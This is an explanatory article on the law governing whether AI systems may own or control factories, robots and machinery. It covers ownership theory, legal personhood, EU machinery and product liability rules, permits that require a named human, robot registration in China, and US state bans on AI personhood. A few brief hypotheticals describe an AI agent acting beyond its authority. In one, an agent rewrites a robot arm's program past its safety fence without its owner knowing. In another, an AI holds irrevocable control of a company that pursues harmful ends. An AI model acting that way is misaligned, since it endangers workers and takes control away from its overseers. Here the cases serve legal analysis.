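# AI systems as owners of factories, robots and equipment: the legal permissions and their risks

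## What it takes, in law, to own and control a factory

Physical capital means durable things that people use to produce other things, such as machine tools, robots, factories, power plants and data centres. In almost every country, people and companies may own physical capital, but an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not own anything. For most of the history of computing, this rule had no practical importance because software could not run a business. It began to matter with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as placing orders or steering machines, without step-by-step human instruction. By 2026, several US states had banned legal personhood for AI, while Delaware and Argentina were considering whether to allow companies that AI agents would run and that could hold property.

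The dispute is about both commerce and safety. A factory earns money for whoever controls it, and controlling enough factories would bring real power. The machines inside can also hurt people, who then need somebody to sue. A factory's owner has several separate rights, and an AI system could have some of them without the rest. How far a given law affects these concerns therefore depends on which of those rights it covers.

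### What an owner has

The standard list of those rights comes from A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which counts eleven "incidents" of ownership. *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) describes Honoré as internationally known for work on the subject. Someone who owns a milling machine may possess it, use it, decide how others use it and keep the income it earns. The owner may also sell it, scrap it, pledge it as security for a loan, and keep everybody else away from it. These rights do not expire after a set time. The list also includes burdens. The owner must not use the machine in ways that harm others, and a court may take it to satisfy the owner's unpaid debts.

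Owners often split this collection up. A workshop that leases its milling machine can possess and use it but cannot sell or pledge it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes the same lesson from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and found that someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it.

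For machinery, the most important distinction is between title and control. Title is ownership that courts will enforce against others, and control is the practical power to decide what the asset does. An infant who inherits a factory has title immediately, but a guardian controls it for many years. In ancient Rome, a slave could have control without title through the *peculium*, a fund that the slave's owner allowed the slave to manage. Kurki (2019) explains in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that the slave could trade and make contracts with the fund, while the master held title to whatever the slave acquired, owed creditors no more than the fund was worth, and could end the arrangement at will. A statute that denies title to AI systems therefore does not settle how much control they may have.

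### Legal persons

Only a legal person can hold title. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans have this status from birth, and states have chosen to extend it to companies. Chesterman (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that the status typically lets a company make contracts, borrow, own property and sue, and also exposes it to lawsuits and criminal convictions.

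Legal personhood is separate from moral status. A shell company can own a field even though it cannot suffer. Cattle cannot own one, although they can suffer and most legal systems forbid some forms of cruelty to them. Kurki applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a legislature might let an AI system act as an independent commercial party for economic efficiency, or to allocate risk, without accepting that the system matters for its own sake.

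*Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) describes personhood as a bundle of separate incidents, much like ownership. Infants have those that require no capacity to act, including protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, and immunity from being owned. Adults also have the power to make contracts and run their own affairs, and they bear legal responsibility for what they do. Lawmakers can grant such powers one at a time and with conditions. In Finland, a fifteen-year-old may join a religious community only with the guardians' written consent, while a twelve-year-old can block a change of membership but not start one.

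Most legal scholars have held a simpler view, that anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. This view draws a sharp boundary, which Kurki concedes the bundle theory lacks. But a Virginia statute gives small delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", which, read literally, would make them persons under this view. Kurki replies that even bicycles have rights under the same statute, and that a driver who ran over a delivery robot would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot. For factories, the bundle theory is more useful because applying it means asking which particular power an AI system would get.

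### How a company holds a machine

Most factories belong to companies, and a company's owners do not own its machines. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* states, "A member has no interest in specific limited liability company property." A member is an owner of a limited liability company (LLC), so even someone who owns an entire LLC does not own a lathe that belongs to it.

According to Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, a firm needs somebody with authority to commit it to contracts and a pool of assets to back those contracts before others will deal with it. Company law creates this pool by separating the company's assets from those of its members, who own the company. If a member defaults on a personal loan, the lender cannot seize the company's lathe, and can at most take over the member's position as owner. If the company fails, its creditors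 can take the lathe but not the member's house.

Limited liability means that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts from their own property, such as a house. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this much less important than the rule that stops the owners' personal creditors from taking the company's assets, because private contracts could not practicably replace that rule. Their judgement concerns lenders and suppliers, who choose to deal with the company and can bargain over terms. A passer-by injured by the company's robot had no chance to bargain, and may be able to collect only from the company's assets.

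### A machine shop, step by step

Suppose an AI agent sets out to acquire and run a small robotic machine shop with two computer-controlled mills, a lathe, and a robot arm to load them. The agent is not a legal person, so a woman named Ana forms an LLC, becomes its only member, and lets the agent run the company.

The business first needs a bank account, which requires the legal capacity to be a bank's customer. Today only a human being or a legal entity, such as Ana's company, has that capacity. Banks generally also want to know the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The agent gets login credentials and a spending limit, and it pays bills with the company's money.

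Renting a unit on an industrial estate requires the power to contract and to hold a lease, both of which belong to the company. The agent can still find the unit, negotiate the rent and sign electronically, and the signature binds the company. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts in the United States, already validates contracts made by software without recognising the software as a person. Because the company has no assets yet, a careful landlord will ask for a large deposit or for Ana's personal guarantee. If she gives the guarantee, she loses her limited liability for that one debt.

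To buy the mills with borrowed money, the company needs the legal capacity to own property and to owe money. It also needs an owner's right to pledge the mills, because the lender will want a claim on them in case the repayments stop. An AI agent acting in its own name would fail at this step even if the seller were willing, because it could not receive title and so would have nothing to offer as security.

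A factory will probably need some operating permits, such as those for building use, fire safety or waste coolant. Which permits it needs depends on its location and manufacturing process, and safety and licensing rules for machinery vary a good deal. The company or person operating the site ordinarily applies for the permits, since an inspector who finds a fault needs someone who can be ordered to fix it.

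To insure property, a policyholder must have an insurable interest in it, meaning that damage to the property would cause the policyholder a loss. If the shop burned down, the company would lose its machines and the lender would lose its security. The agent would fail in its goal but would lose nothing it owned, so the company has to take out the policy.

Electricity is easy to get at this scale. The company opens an account with the supplier and perhaps pays a deposit. For a data centre or a steelworks, though, a grid connection can be among the hardest permissions to get. The company also needs to hire a technician to clear jams and change worn cutting tools. The agent may set the technician's shifts and assign the day's tasks, but the company is the employer, so it must pay the wages and payroll taxes and keep the workplace safe.

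Selling the finished parts requires the power to transfer title to them. The company has that power because it owned the metal they were made from. The agent can quote prices and accept orders on the company's behalf, and a customer with a defective part has a claim against the company.

After a profitable year, the agent picks out a second shop. The company already has the legal capacity to buy, borrow and hire, so it needs only a lease and permits for the new site. It can also set up a subsidiary to hold the new machines, as companies routinely do. The main remaining check is Ana, who can take the profits out or leave them in. If she has given the agent standing authority to reinvest, nobody on the company's side has to approve the second shop or any later ones.

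In this example, the agent has done most of the managerial work without holding any of the permissions in its own right. The arrangement remains under human authority because Ana can withdraw the agent's credentials, replace it or close the company.

### A ladder of permissions

The steps in the example can be arranged by how much legal power the AI system has and by who could take that power away.

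| Permission | What the AI system may do | Who has title to the machines | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate machines | Run the mills and the robot arm | A person or company | Whoever runs the site |
| Spend money | Buy tools and materials within a budget | A person or company | Whoever funds the budget |
| Sign contracts | Commit the business to leases, loans and sales | A person or company | The business, though contracts already signed usually stand |
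| Manage a company | Decide what the company buys, makes and sells | The company | Its directors or owners |
| Hold title through a company with an owner | Have the last word on each asset of a company set up for it to run | The AI-run company | The owner |
| Hold title through an ownerless company | The same, with no owner above it | The ownerless company | A court or public authority |
| Hold title in its own name | Own, sell and pledge machines itself | The AI system | A court or public authority |

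Investment banks have for years used trading programs that buy and sell at superhuman speed. Kurki classes these programs as plain tools, because they use the bank's money and every trade counts as the bank's own. Software faces a formal obstacle to managing a company, because most jurisdictions require directors to be human beings, as Chesterman notes. Directors who delegate decisions to an AI system generally remain responsible for them. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program, Vital, to its board, but the managing partner later conceded that the firm only treated it as a member with observer status.

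On the fifth rung, the owner gives up day-to-day decisions but keeps the power to end the whole arrangement. Kurki's example is a bank that creates a subsidiary for an AI system to run and promises not to interfere in its trades. The bank could no longer cancel individual trades, but it could shut the subsidiary down, so Kurki compares the arrangement to the Roman *peculium* and does not regard the AI system as a full legal person. Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as manager and a single member as owner, is also on this rung. The member must be someone the law recognises. For ordinary LLCs, the Delaware Code provides that "a person" may join as a member, and that word is not usually read to include an AI system.

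An ownerless company has no human or corporate owner, so whatever runs it has sole control of its assets. Some scholars argue that existing US statutes already make such a company possible. Kurki accepts that an AI system in irrevocable control of one would be a legal person, even if a programming error had led it to pursue purposes that harmed everyone, including its creator. Kurki adds that it would probably be a moral mistake for a legal system to allow this.

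If an AI system were to own a factory itself, the law would also have to establish what exactly the owner is. A company has a registration and an address and stays the same company when its managers change, whereas an AI system may run in many copies and change with every update. Leibo and colleagues argue that any AI person would need a stable "address" through which others could identify it and hold it to its obligations, perhaps an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity.

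The ladder is a simplification. The infant with the factory holds title to it in its own name but has none of the powers further down the ladder, and a legislature could treat an AI system the same way, with a human guardian in charge. Lawmakers could also separate responsibility from power by letting an AI system sign any contract it chose while making its operator pay for all the harm it did.

### What sets machinery apart from money and data

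Most AI agents in business so far have handled money and information. Money can cross a border in seconds and data can sit on servers in several countries at once, but a factory stays where it is. An inspector can visit it, measure its electricity use and count its machines, and a court officer can padlock the door. Courts can also act against physical property when its owner is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues describe how, under maritime law, the authorities can arrest a ship whose owner is hiding behind foreign shell companies, and a court can order its sale to pay the claim if nobody comes forward to defend it. They suggest similar treatment for AI systems that do harm and have no identifiable owner, including seizure of the capital they operate with. A factory should be easier to seize than a ship, as long as it is in a country whose courts are willing to act.

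Machinery can also injure or kill people directly, and a death cannot be reversed or made good with money as a bad trade can. In 1981 a worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory entered a restricted zone to repair an industrial robot without shutting it down properly. The robot pushed him against a neighbouring machine and killed him.

The last difference is that physical capital can produce more of itself. Ana's shop could use its mills to cut many of the parts for another mill, though the company would still have to buy the motors, bearings and control electronics. Copying software costs far less, but each copy needs hardware to run on. A shop that grows by buying machines needs sellers, and usually lenders, to agree to each purchase. A shop that made most of its own equipment would depend much less on their consent.

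## Who may own and run machines, robots and factories today

A growing factory needs the consent of regulators as well as sellers and lenders. Regulators need someone they can hold to the rules, so machinery law, workplace law and most permits assume that every machine has a legal person responsible for it, whom officials can inspect, fine or order to stop. These rules hardly ever concern the owner's intelligence. A company whose directors know nothing about metalwork may buy the same press as a company full of engineers, provided it carries out the same duties.

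An AI system acting in its own name fails at almost every step, because no authority can collect a fine from it. A company run by an AI agent passes most of the same steps, because the duties belong to the company. Such a company has trouble mainly where a permit depends on a particular human or where the law restricts who may own an asset.

### Making, importing and altering a machine

The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Regulation 2023/1230, sets safety duties for most machines that businesses sell in the European Union (EU). According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the older Machinery Directive. Each duty belongs to a role in the supply chain that only a human being or another legal person can fill.

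The manufacturer has the most duties. It must assess the machine's risks, guard against them, keep technical documents that inspectors can demand, and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU requirements. An importer must check that a foreign manufacturer has done all this and put its own name and address on the machine. No machine may go on sale unless a business or person established in the EU is responsible for dealing with the authorities about it.

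A factory that builds a machine for its own use also counts as the manufacturer and takes on a manufacturer's duties. If Ana's shop were in Germany and built itself a third mill, it would have to assess and document that mill even though nobody sold it.

Someone who later alters a machine can take on the same duties. Under the regulation, an alteration is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine now needs significant new protective measures. Welding on a part can qualify, and so can changing the software. Whoever makes the change must reassess the machine. An AI agent might make such a change by rewriting a robot arm's program so that the arm swings harder than its safety fence can withstand. Since the agent is not a person, the duty would presumably fall on the company using it, whose human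 owner may not know about the change.

### Machines that learn

The new regulation is partly a response to machines that go on learning after the sale. A manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable software updates and any behaviour the machine is meant to develop as it works more autonomously. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a guide from the European farm machinery industry, explains that manufacturers must therefore consider in particular the space the machine will move in and the tasks it will perform. Safety software must also store data each time it makes a decision.

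The annex to the regulation adds two limits for machines whose behaviour evolves. The control system must not take the machine outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The second limit comes close to requiring human authority over a learning machine, but its stated purpose is only to keep the machine safe, and it does not specify who should have the power to make corrections.

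Some machines that learn must also pass an outside assessment before they go on sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that require this, and one is safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves. This category would include a neural network that keeps learning and stops a robot arm when somebody steps into its path. It would not include a network that only chooses which part the arm should make next, or an AI agent that decides how many arms to buy.

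Until July 2026, makers of such machines were also due to face the full requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the act's provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI, including those on human oversight, to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery rules begin to apply in January 2027, so they may lack these requirements for about eighteen months.

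The same amendment clarifies which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. Software meant only for automation or better performance does not have a safety function, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that manages a factory may or may not count, depending on whether its mistakes can directly affect the machines.

People injured by a defective machine can rely on a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care, and software counts as a product. A court deciding whether a machine was defective must consider the effect of the machine's ability to keep learning after the sale.

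A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or updates that remained under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Only human beings can claim compensation, so a technician with a crushed hand could claim but a company with a wrecked lathe could not. They cannot claim for property that they use exclusively for professional purposes.

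### Installing robots and working beside them

A robot arm can do little until someone bolts it down, fits a gripper, programs it and puts barriers around it. The industry calls the firm that does this an integrator. EU law usually treats a bare arm as partly completed machinery, and treats the integrator as the manufacturer of the finished installation.

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition replaced one from 2011. Its first part covers the robot and its second covers the installation around it. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes guidance on people working next to robots, which used to be a separate document. It has no separate rules for robots that learn. Speed limits, guarded zones and emergency stops have to work whatever the robot's program does. This suits learning robots fairly well, because nobody can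 test in advance every movement they might develop.

Once the robot is running, US law places the main safety duties on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for industrial robots, so it relies on this general duty and on general machinery rules. OSHA can use a standard such as ISO 10218 as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, although the standard does not bind employers by itself. The employer's duty continues when wear, a new program or learning changes how a machine behaves.

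Before a technician services a machine, the employer must normally have it cut off from its energy source and the switch locked. A stop button or software command does not satisfy this rule. The rule matters particularly for machines under software control because, with the power locked off, neither a faulty program nor an AI agent could restart a robot arm while someone was within its reach.

The act defines an employer as a person in business "who has employees", so a company whose factory ran entirely without staff would not be an employer. If a contractor sent in a technician to clear a jam, the contractor would owe the technician a safe workplace, but the company's responsibility would depend mostly on state law about negligence and dangerous premises. EU law on work equipment also places its duties on employers, so it could have the same gap.

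### Permits that depend on a human being

An ordinary machine shop often needs only a company name on its application. More dangerous activities tend to require a named human who meets certain conditions, so an AI-run company would have to find someone willing to take the position.

American explosives law has the most direct version of this requirement. A business that wants a federal licence to make or deal in explosives must identify every "responsible person", which the statute defines as an individual with the power to direct the applicant's management and policies on explosives. Each must supply fingerprints and a photograph and pass a background check. An AI agent that decided how much explosive to buy and where to store it would have that power, but it is not an individual and could not supply fingerprints. A company could still name a human manager who kept formal authority and followed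 the agent's advice. It could not avoid the requirement by incorporating in a state with looser rules, because the power to waive licences in Delaware's draft AIC bill could not extend to federal law.

A drug manufacturer in the EU must always have the services of at least one "qualified person", typically someone with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and at least two years of practical experience. This person must certify that each batch meets the legal requirements before the company sells it. An AI system could run the production line and analyse the test results, but the company still couldn't sell the batch without the qualified person's signature. Because the check is repeated for every batch, it is harder to reduce to a formality than a requirement to name someone on an application form.

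Large sources of air pollution in the United States need an operating permit, and a "responsible official" must certify that the application and later compliance reports are true, accurate and complete. For a company, this is usually a senior officer or the manager of a large plant. The official must make a "reasonable inquiry" before signing and can go to prison for knowingly making a false statement. The official's role is more to accept liability than to provide expertise. Signing whatever an AI agent had prepared would be a personal risk, so the official has a reason to check the figures.

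Local governments have begun to write such conditions for robots themselves. The National Law Review's *The Future Is Here! If You Want to Deploy a Commercial Robot* describes an ordinance that took effect in San Mateo County, California, on 29 October 2026. Businesses that serve the public in the county's unincorporated areas need an annual permit for each mobile autonomous robot and each location. A trained human supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot operates in an area open to customers. A business that has reason to believe a robot has harmed someone must stop using the robot immediately and report the incident within five business days.

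The ordinance also requires plans for emergency manual shutdown and for workers whom the robots displace. It does not cover fixed-path automation, and it would not apply to a factory closed to the public. Still, it shows that a legislature can require people to be present in a building without restricting who owns the machines inside.

### Assets that only some may own

The closest precedents for forbidding AI ownership are laws that bar certain people or companies from owning certain assets. Most of these laws restrict owners by nationality. Some limit who can hold title, some limit the share of votes an owner can hold, and others limit who can have control.

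| Asset | Whom the rule excludes | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors | Foreign owners, with exceptions since 2024 for many allied countries | Ownership, control or domination, with no fixed percentage |
| US-registered aircraft | Most foreign owners | Title to the aircraft; for a company to count as American, also at least 75% of the votes, the nationality of its president and two-thirds of its directors and managing officers, and actual control |
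| Ships carrying goods between US ports | Companies less than 75% American | Title to the shares, voting power, or control by any other means |
| Farmland in North Dakota | Most companies, including American ones | Owning or leasing the land |
| US businesses under investment screening | Foreign investors who pose a security risk | Control by any means; in sensitive businesses, also certain board seats or access to information |
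| British businesses under investment screening | Any buyer who poses a security risk, including British ones | More than 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, or material influence over policy |

Officials can check a rule based only on title by looking at a register, but such a rule is easy to get around. Foreign owners have often used American aircraft through a trust, in which an American trustee holds title and registers the plane. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by limiting the beneficiaries' influence. A plane does not qualify for registration if foreigners together have more than a quarter of the power to direct or remove the trustee.

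Shipping law goes further. A company does not meet the 75% test if an American shareholder holds the shares in trust for a foreigner, or if any contract or understanding lets foreigners exercise more than a quarter of the votes. A final clause covers control by any other means. A legislature that wanted to keep AI systems from owning ships through a human nominee could copy most of this wording, but it would first have to decide what it means for software to control a shareholder.

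Control tests cover more arrangements, but they also lead to more disputes. In 2012 a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French state-controlled utility owned all of the applicant. A case over two reactors in Texas was less clear. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba owned only about a tenth of the applicant but was supplying most of its money. The commission's staff considered this foreign control, but a licensing board disagreed in 2014. An AI agent that manages a company's spending without owning any shares would raise a similar problem.

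Investment screening has perhaps the broadest definition of control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States treats control as the power to decide important matters for a business, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements, and whether or not anyone uses that power. Examples in the regulations include selling or pledging a company's main assets and closing or moving its factories. An AI agent with standing authority over a factory could easily have such powers. But the test applies only to control by a *foreign person*, and software is not a person. If a foreign developer could steer the agent from abroad, the committee could arguably treat the developer as controlling the business.

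The British screening law and North Dakota's farmland law are closer precedents because neither depends on nationality. British ministers can block a purchase even by a British buyer if it threatens national security, and buyers must give notice of larger deals in sectors that include advanced robotics and AI. North Dakota voters banned corporate farming in 1932, though the state now allows family farms to incorporate if their shareholders are close relatives and meet other conditions. The North Dakota law bars a type of legal person from owning a type of physical capital, as a ban on factory ownership by AI-run companies would.

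In 2006 a federal appeals court struck down a Nebraska law that required a family member to live on an incorporated farm or take part in its daily labour and management. The court found that the law discriminated against owners from other states. A state that required a resident human manager for every robotic factory might face the same objection, but it could probably reduce the risk by letting the manager live anywhere.

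Under nearly all these laws, an AI-run company with an American owner would count as American. It would have trouble where the laws require humans to hold particular posts. For example, an American company needs directors and officers who are citizens to register an aircraft, and an AI system could not be one of those citizens.

### Robots that one party owns and another controls

Factories worldwide operated 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The federation (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with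 at least three axes, so these figures include robot arms but not delivery robots on wheels.

Many factories buy their robots, often on credit. Others lease them from a bank or the supplier, which remains the owner. In a third arrangement, called robots as a service, the customer pays a subscription or a fee for the work done, and the supplier typically owns, maintains and updates the robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) reported that the fleet of professional service robots under such contracts had grown by 31%, as companies tried to avoid a large initial investment.

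Suppliers worldwide still provide these robots mainly by selling them outright. In the United States, however, the service model is already dominant for transport and logistics robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025. The federation's figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so the real total is probably higher.

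Subscribing would be the easiest way for an AI agent to obtain robots. Ana's agent could bring ten of them into the shop without a loan or any transfer of title, as long as the company paid the monthly bill. A law against AI ownership would not affect this arrangement. But unlike a seller, the supplier could end the contract and take the robots back.

Often the supplier does not have to collect the machines. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial law that US states have largely adopted, a lessor or secured lender may make business equipment unusable after a default if it can do so without a breach of the peace. If the equipment is connected to a network, this can take a single command. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken almost $5 million worth of farm machinery, including combine harvesters, from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of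 it to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

Remote access can also give control to somebody who is neither the owner nor the user. The International Federation of Robotics notes that humanoid robots often still need a human operator to steer them remotely. The US government has treated such access as a security problem. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Steptoe's *FCC adds advanced robotic devices to the Covered List* explains that equipment on the list cannot receive a new FCC authorisation.

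Conventus Law's *What You Need to Know* reports that the FCC's concerns included data collection and remote manipulation of increasingly autonomous robots. A robot counts as foreign unless it qualifies as a domestic product under US procurement rules. A humanoid made in a Chinese factory is foreign even if an American company owns it and runs American software on it. The rule uses the place of manufacture as a proxy for control because the place is much easier to check, but it does not identify who can send the robot commands.

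### Registering humanoid robots

Most industrial robots have a serial number but no entry in a public register like those for cars or aircraft. In May 2026, China began to build something closer to such a register for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a standard that gives every humanoid robot a 29-digit code identifying the country, the enterprise, the model and the individual machine. Robots without a code may not enter the Chinese market, and manufacturers must recall products in which they discover a common defect. Over 100 companies had joined by that month, and more than 28,000 robots had codes.

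The code cannot change during a robot's life. Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports that a repairer who replaces a key part must have authorisation, link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. Before the robot is recycled, somebody must erase its data and remove its links to accounts or other systems. An official quoted in the article says one reason for the scheme is that blame is hard to assign, because without reliable data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. Zhou also notes that the standard's success depends on large-scale implementation, which has not happened yet.

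The code identifies a robot's body and origin. None of its four parts identifies the owner, and two robots with different codes could run the same AI system. If an AI agent controlled a thousand humanoids through several companies, investigators could use the codes to trace each robot to its manufacturer, but they would need sales or company records to link the robots to each other.

China is now considering a compulsory version. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the industry ministry said in early December that it would seek comments on a mandatory national standard for humanoids. The standard would require a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot and define responsibilities for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Owners are not on the reported list, so an owner who does not operate the robot might have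 no duties under the standard. The number of humanoids is growing fast. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales worldwide of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use in 2025, while Global Times reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

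## The case for forbidding AI systems to own property

Nearly all the rules on machines, permits and registration are based on the assumption that a person or a company is responsible for each machine. Some American legislators want to make that assumption law, so that no AI system can ever be the owner. They propose exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems are not legal persons or may not hold specified rights, such as the right to own property. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that lawmakers in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022 and that four states have enacted one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

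An exclusion law changes little at first, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Its main effect is to limit what judges can do later. American courts can develop the law case by case, and without a statute forbidding it, a court might one day recognise an AI system as a person.

### Why the sponsors want a ban

Cody Maynard, the Republican who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, calls AI a man-made tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). On this view, whatever a tool earns belongs to the person using it, however sophisticated the tool. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican behind Ohio's bill, argued similarly in Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. By that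 reasoning, better AI models would not weaken the case for a ban.

Both legislators also give religious reasons. Claggett appeals to the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God, and Maynard cites the Declaration of Independence, in which rights come from the Creator.

Their second reason, which does not depend on theology, is that people should not escape blame by pointing to a machine. Claggett wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Maynard gives the example of a company that blames the software after its self-driving car causes a crash. Letting AI systems own property could make such evasion easier. A company might give an AI system a few old machines, let it run a dangerous process, and leave injured workers to collect only what the machines were worth.

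Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, argues in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) that the sponsors are wrong to treat human genetics as the test of personhood, because that test cannot explain why companies are persons. But Kalantry also opposes personhood for AI, since it could shield developers from lawsuits. Lawmakers could require an AI system to hold assets or insurance, but nobody knows how much harm the system might do, and the developer would almost certainly have more money than it had set aside for the system.

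The third reason is timing. Claggett told Fox News that the legal framework should be in place before "bad actors start exploiting legal loopholes". The Tennessee sponsors wanted to draw the line "while AI is still in its infancy", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Missouri Senator Mike Moon wants guidelines that let the technology grow within set limits.

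None of these statements includes a reason why an early ban would be easier, but one is easy to infer. Nobody would lose a factory if a ban were passed today. Once AI systems owned a lot of machinery, their lenders, suppliers and employees would have reasons to oppose a ban, and the state would have to break up working businesses or let the AI systems that already own them keep them.

The exclusion laws offer some evidence for this. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces how Representative Tammy Nichols introduced Idaho's first bill in February 2022. The bill denied personhood to "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations, and within a week Nichols introduced a version that protected companies. An early North Dakota Legislative Assembly draft named corporations among the things that could not become persons, although it also had a clause protecting the status of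 existing legal entities. The final law left corporations alone. Companies, like AI systems, are not human, but too many people depend on them for a legislature to take away companies' property rights.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which scored the first Idaho bill favourably, was concerned instead with people's right to own and control technology, which it counts among their property rights. Presumably a person could no longer own an AI system that had enough rights of its own.

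### The laws in force and the bills that stalled

| State | Status by early December 2026 | What the text does about property | What it does about company posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No mention; denies personhood | No mention |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | No mention; excludes AI from "person" | No mention |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No mention; denies personhood | No mention |
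| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | No mention; excludes AI from "person" | No mention |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | No mention; would deny personhood | No mention |
| Ohio | In committee, without a vote | Would bar owning, controlling and holding title | Would void appointments |
| Missouri | Not enacted | Would bar owning, controlling and holding title | Would void appointments |
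| Wisconsin | Not enacted | Would bar owning | Would bar AI from office |

The bills tend to pass by wide margins when a whole chamber votes on them. North Dakota's passed 85 to 5 in the House and 47 to 0 in the Senate. Tennessee's House voted 93 to 2 for its bill, according to FastDemocracy. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports more divided votes in Utah, with 58 to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 along party lines in the Senate.

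Oklahoma's House approved Maynard's bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the bill was still waiting for the Senate to take it up on 21 April, the date of the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). Maynard told High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that many bills had been held up in the Senate that year, and that some of the ideas might return in new versions. He did not think his bill conflicted with President Trump's order discouraging state AI laws, because the bill did not regulate how businesses use AI.

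In Ohio, the delay comes from the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which the bill's sponsor, Claggett, chairs. The committee held three hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A year later, Claggett said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* gives mid-December as the deadline for passing them, so House Bill 469 will probably expire when the session ends.

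Missouri legislators heard House and Senate versions in committee early in 2026, but neither became law. South Carolina and Washington have also considered bans without enacting them. The bills in those two states copy Utah's list of eleven things that cannot be persons, which includes weather and astronomical objects. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT existed, and in many of these debates AI was a side issue for sponsors who were mainly worried about legal rights for rivers and animals.

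### What the four laws leave open

Idaho's *Personhood Status* statute provides that AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". It preserves the status of companies and other legal entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Since only a legal person can hold title, the ban on personhood also stops an AI system from owning equipment such as a lathe, although it does not mention property.

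The cut-off date could leave new types of company unprotected. Idaho recognised LLCs long before 2022, so Ana's machine shop would be safe there. Delaware's proposed AIC would be a new type, so the second sentence might not protect it. An opponent would still have to persuade a court that an AIC is an AI system or an inanimate object, rather than a company with an unusual manager.

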